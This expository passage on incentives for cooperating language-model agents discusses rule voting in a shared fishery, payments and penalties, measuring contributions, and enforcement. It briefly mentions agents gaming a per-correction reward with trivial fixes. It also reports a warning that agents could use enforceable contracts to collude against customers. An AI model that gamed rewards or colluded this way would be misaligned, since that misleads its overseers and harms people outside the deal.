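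Agents can also propose rules, vote on them and have software enforce those that pass, as five agents sharing a fishery did in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026). When fish were plentiful, this raised the rate at which all five survived by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the fishery could not feed all five, however well they shared the catch. Payments have the same limit, because they only divide the gains from cooperation.

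### Payments and penalties as rules

Payments and penalties let an agent choose its action but change what each choice is worth. They are still rules, because someone must decide in advance what counts as a contribution or a violation, how large the payment or fine is, and when it is due. Agents can make some of these decisions, as they did when they wrote contracts or fishing rules, but even then the designer decided how a proposal became binding.

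These rules need a way to measure what each agent did. The boss game counted damage and healing, but much useful work is harder to count. For example, an agent that checks the figures in the bus report contributes by catching errors before readers see them. Paying it for each correction would encourage it to make trivial ones, and paying it only for catching serious errors would leave it unpaid whenever the writers made none.

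The agents also have to respond to the rewards. A language model pursues points or simulated dollars only if its instructions or training make it do so. In the experiments by Tewolde and Bracale Syrnikov and their colleagues, the agents were selfish because their prompts told them to maximise points or profit. An agent told to deliver a program in Go might refuse any payment to accept Rust, because the payment would not help it follow that instruction.

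Finally, someone has to enforce the deal. In these experiments, a program did this by completely controlling the points or profits. Agents from different companies would need an outside party that they all accept and that can move the money. This party may also have to protect people outside the agreement. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents could use the same arrangements to collude. In the Cournot market, for example, one firm could pay the other to stop making a product, and an enforceable contract would make that deal more secure at the customers' expense.
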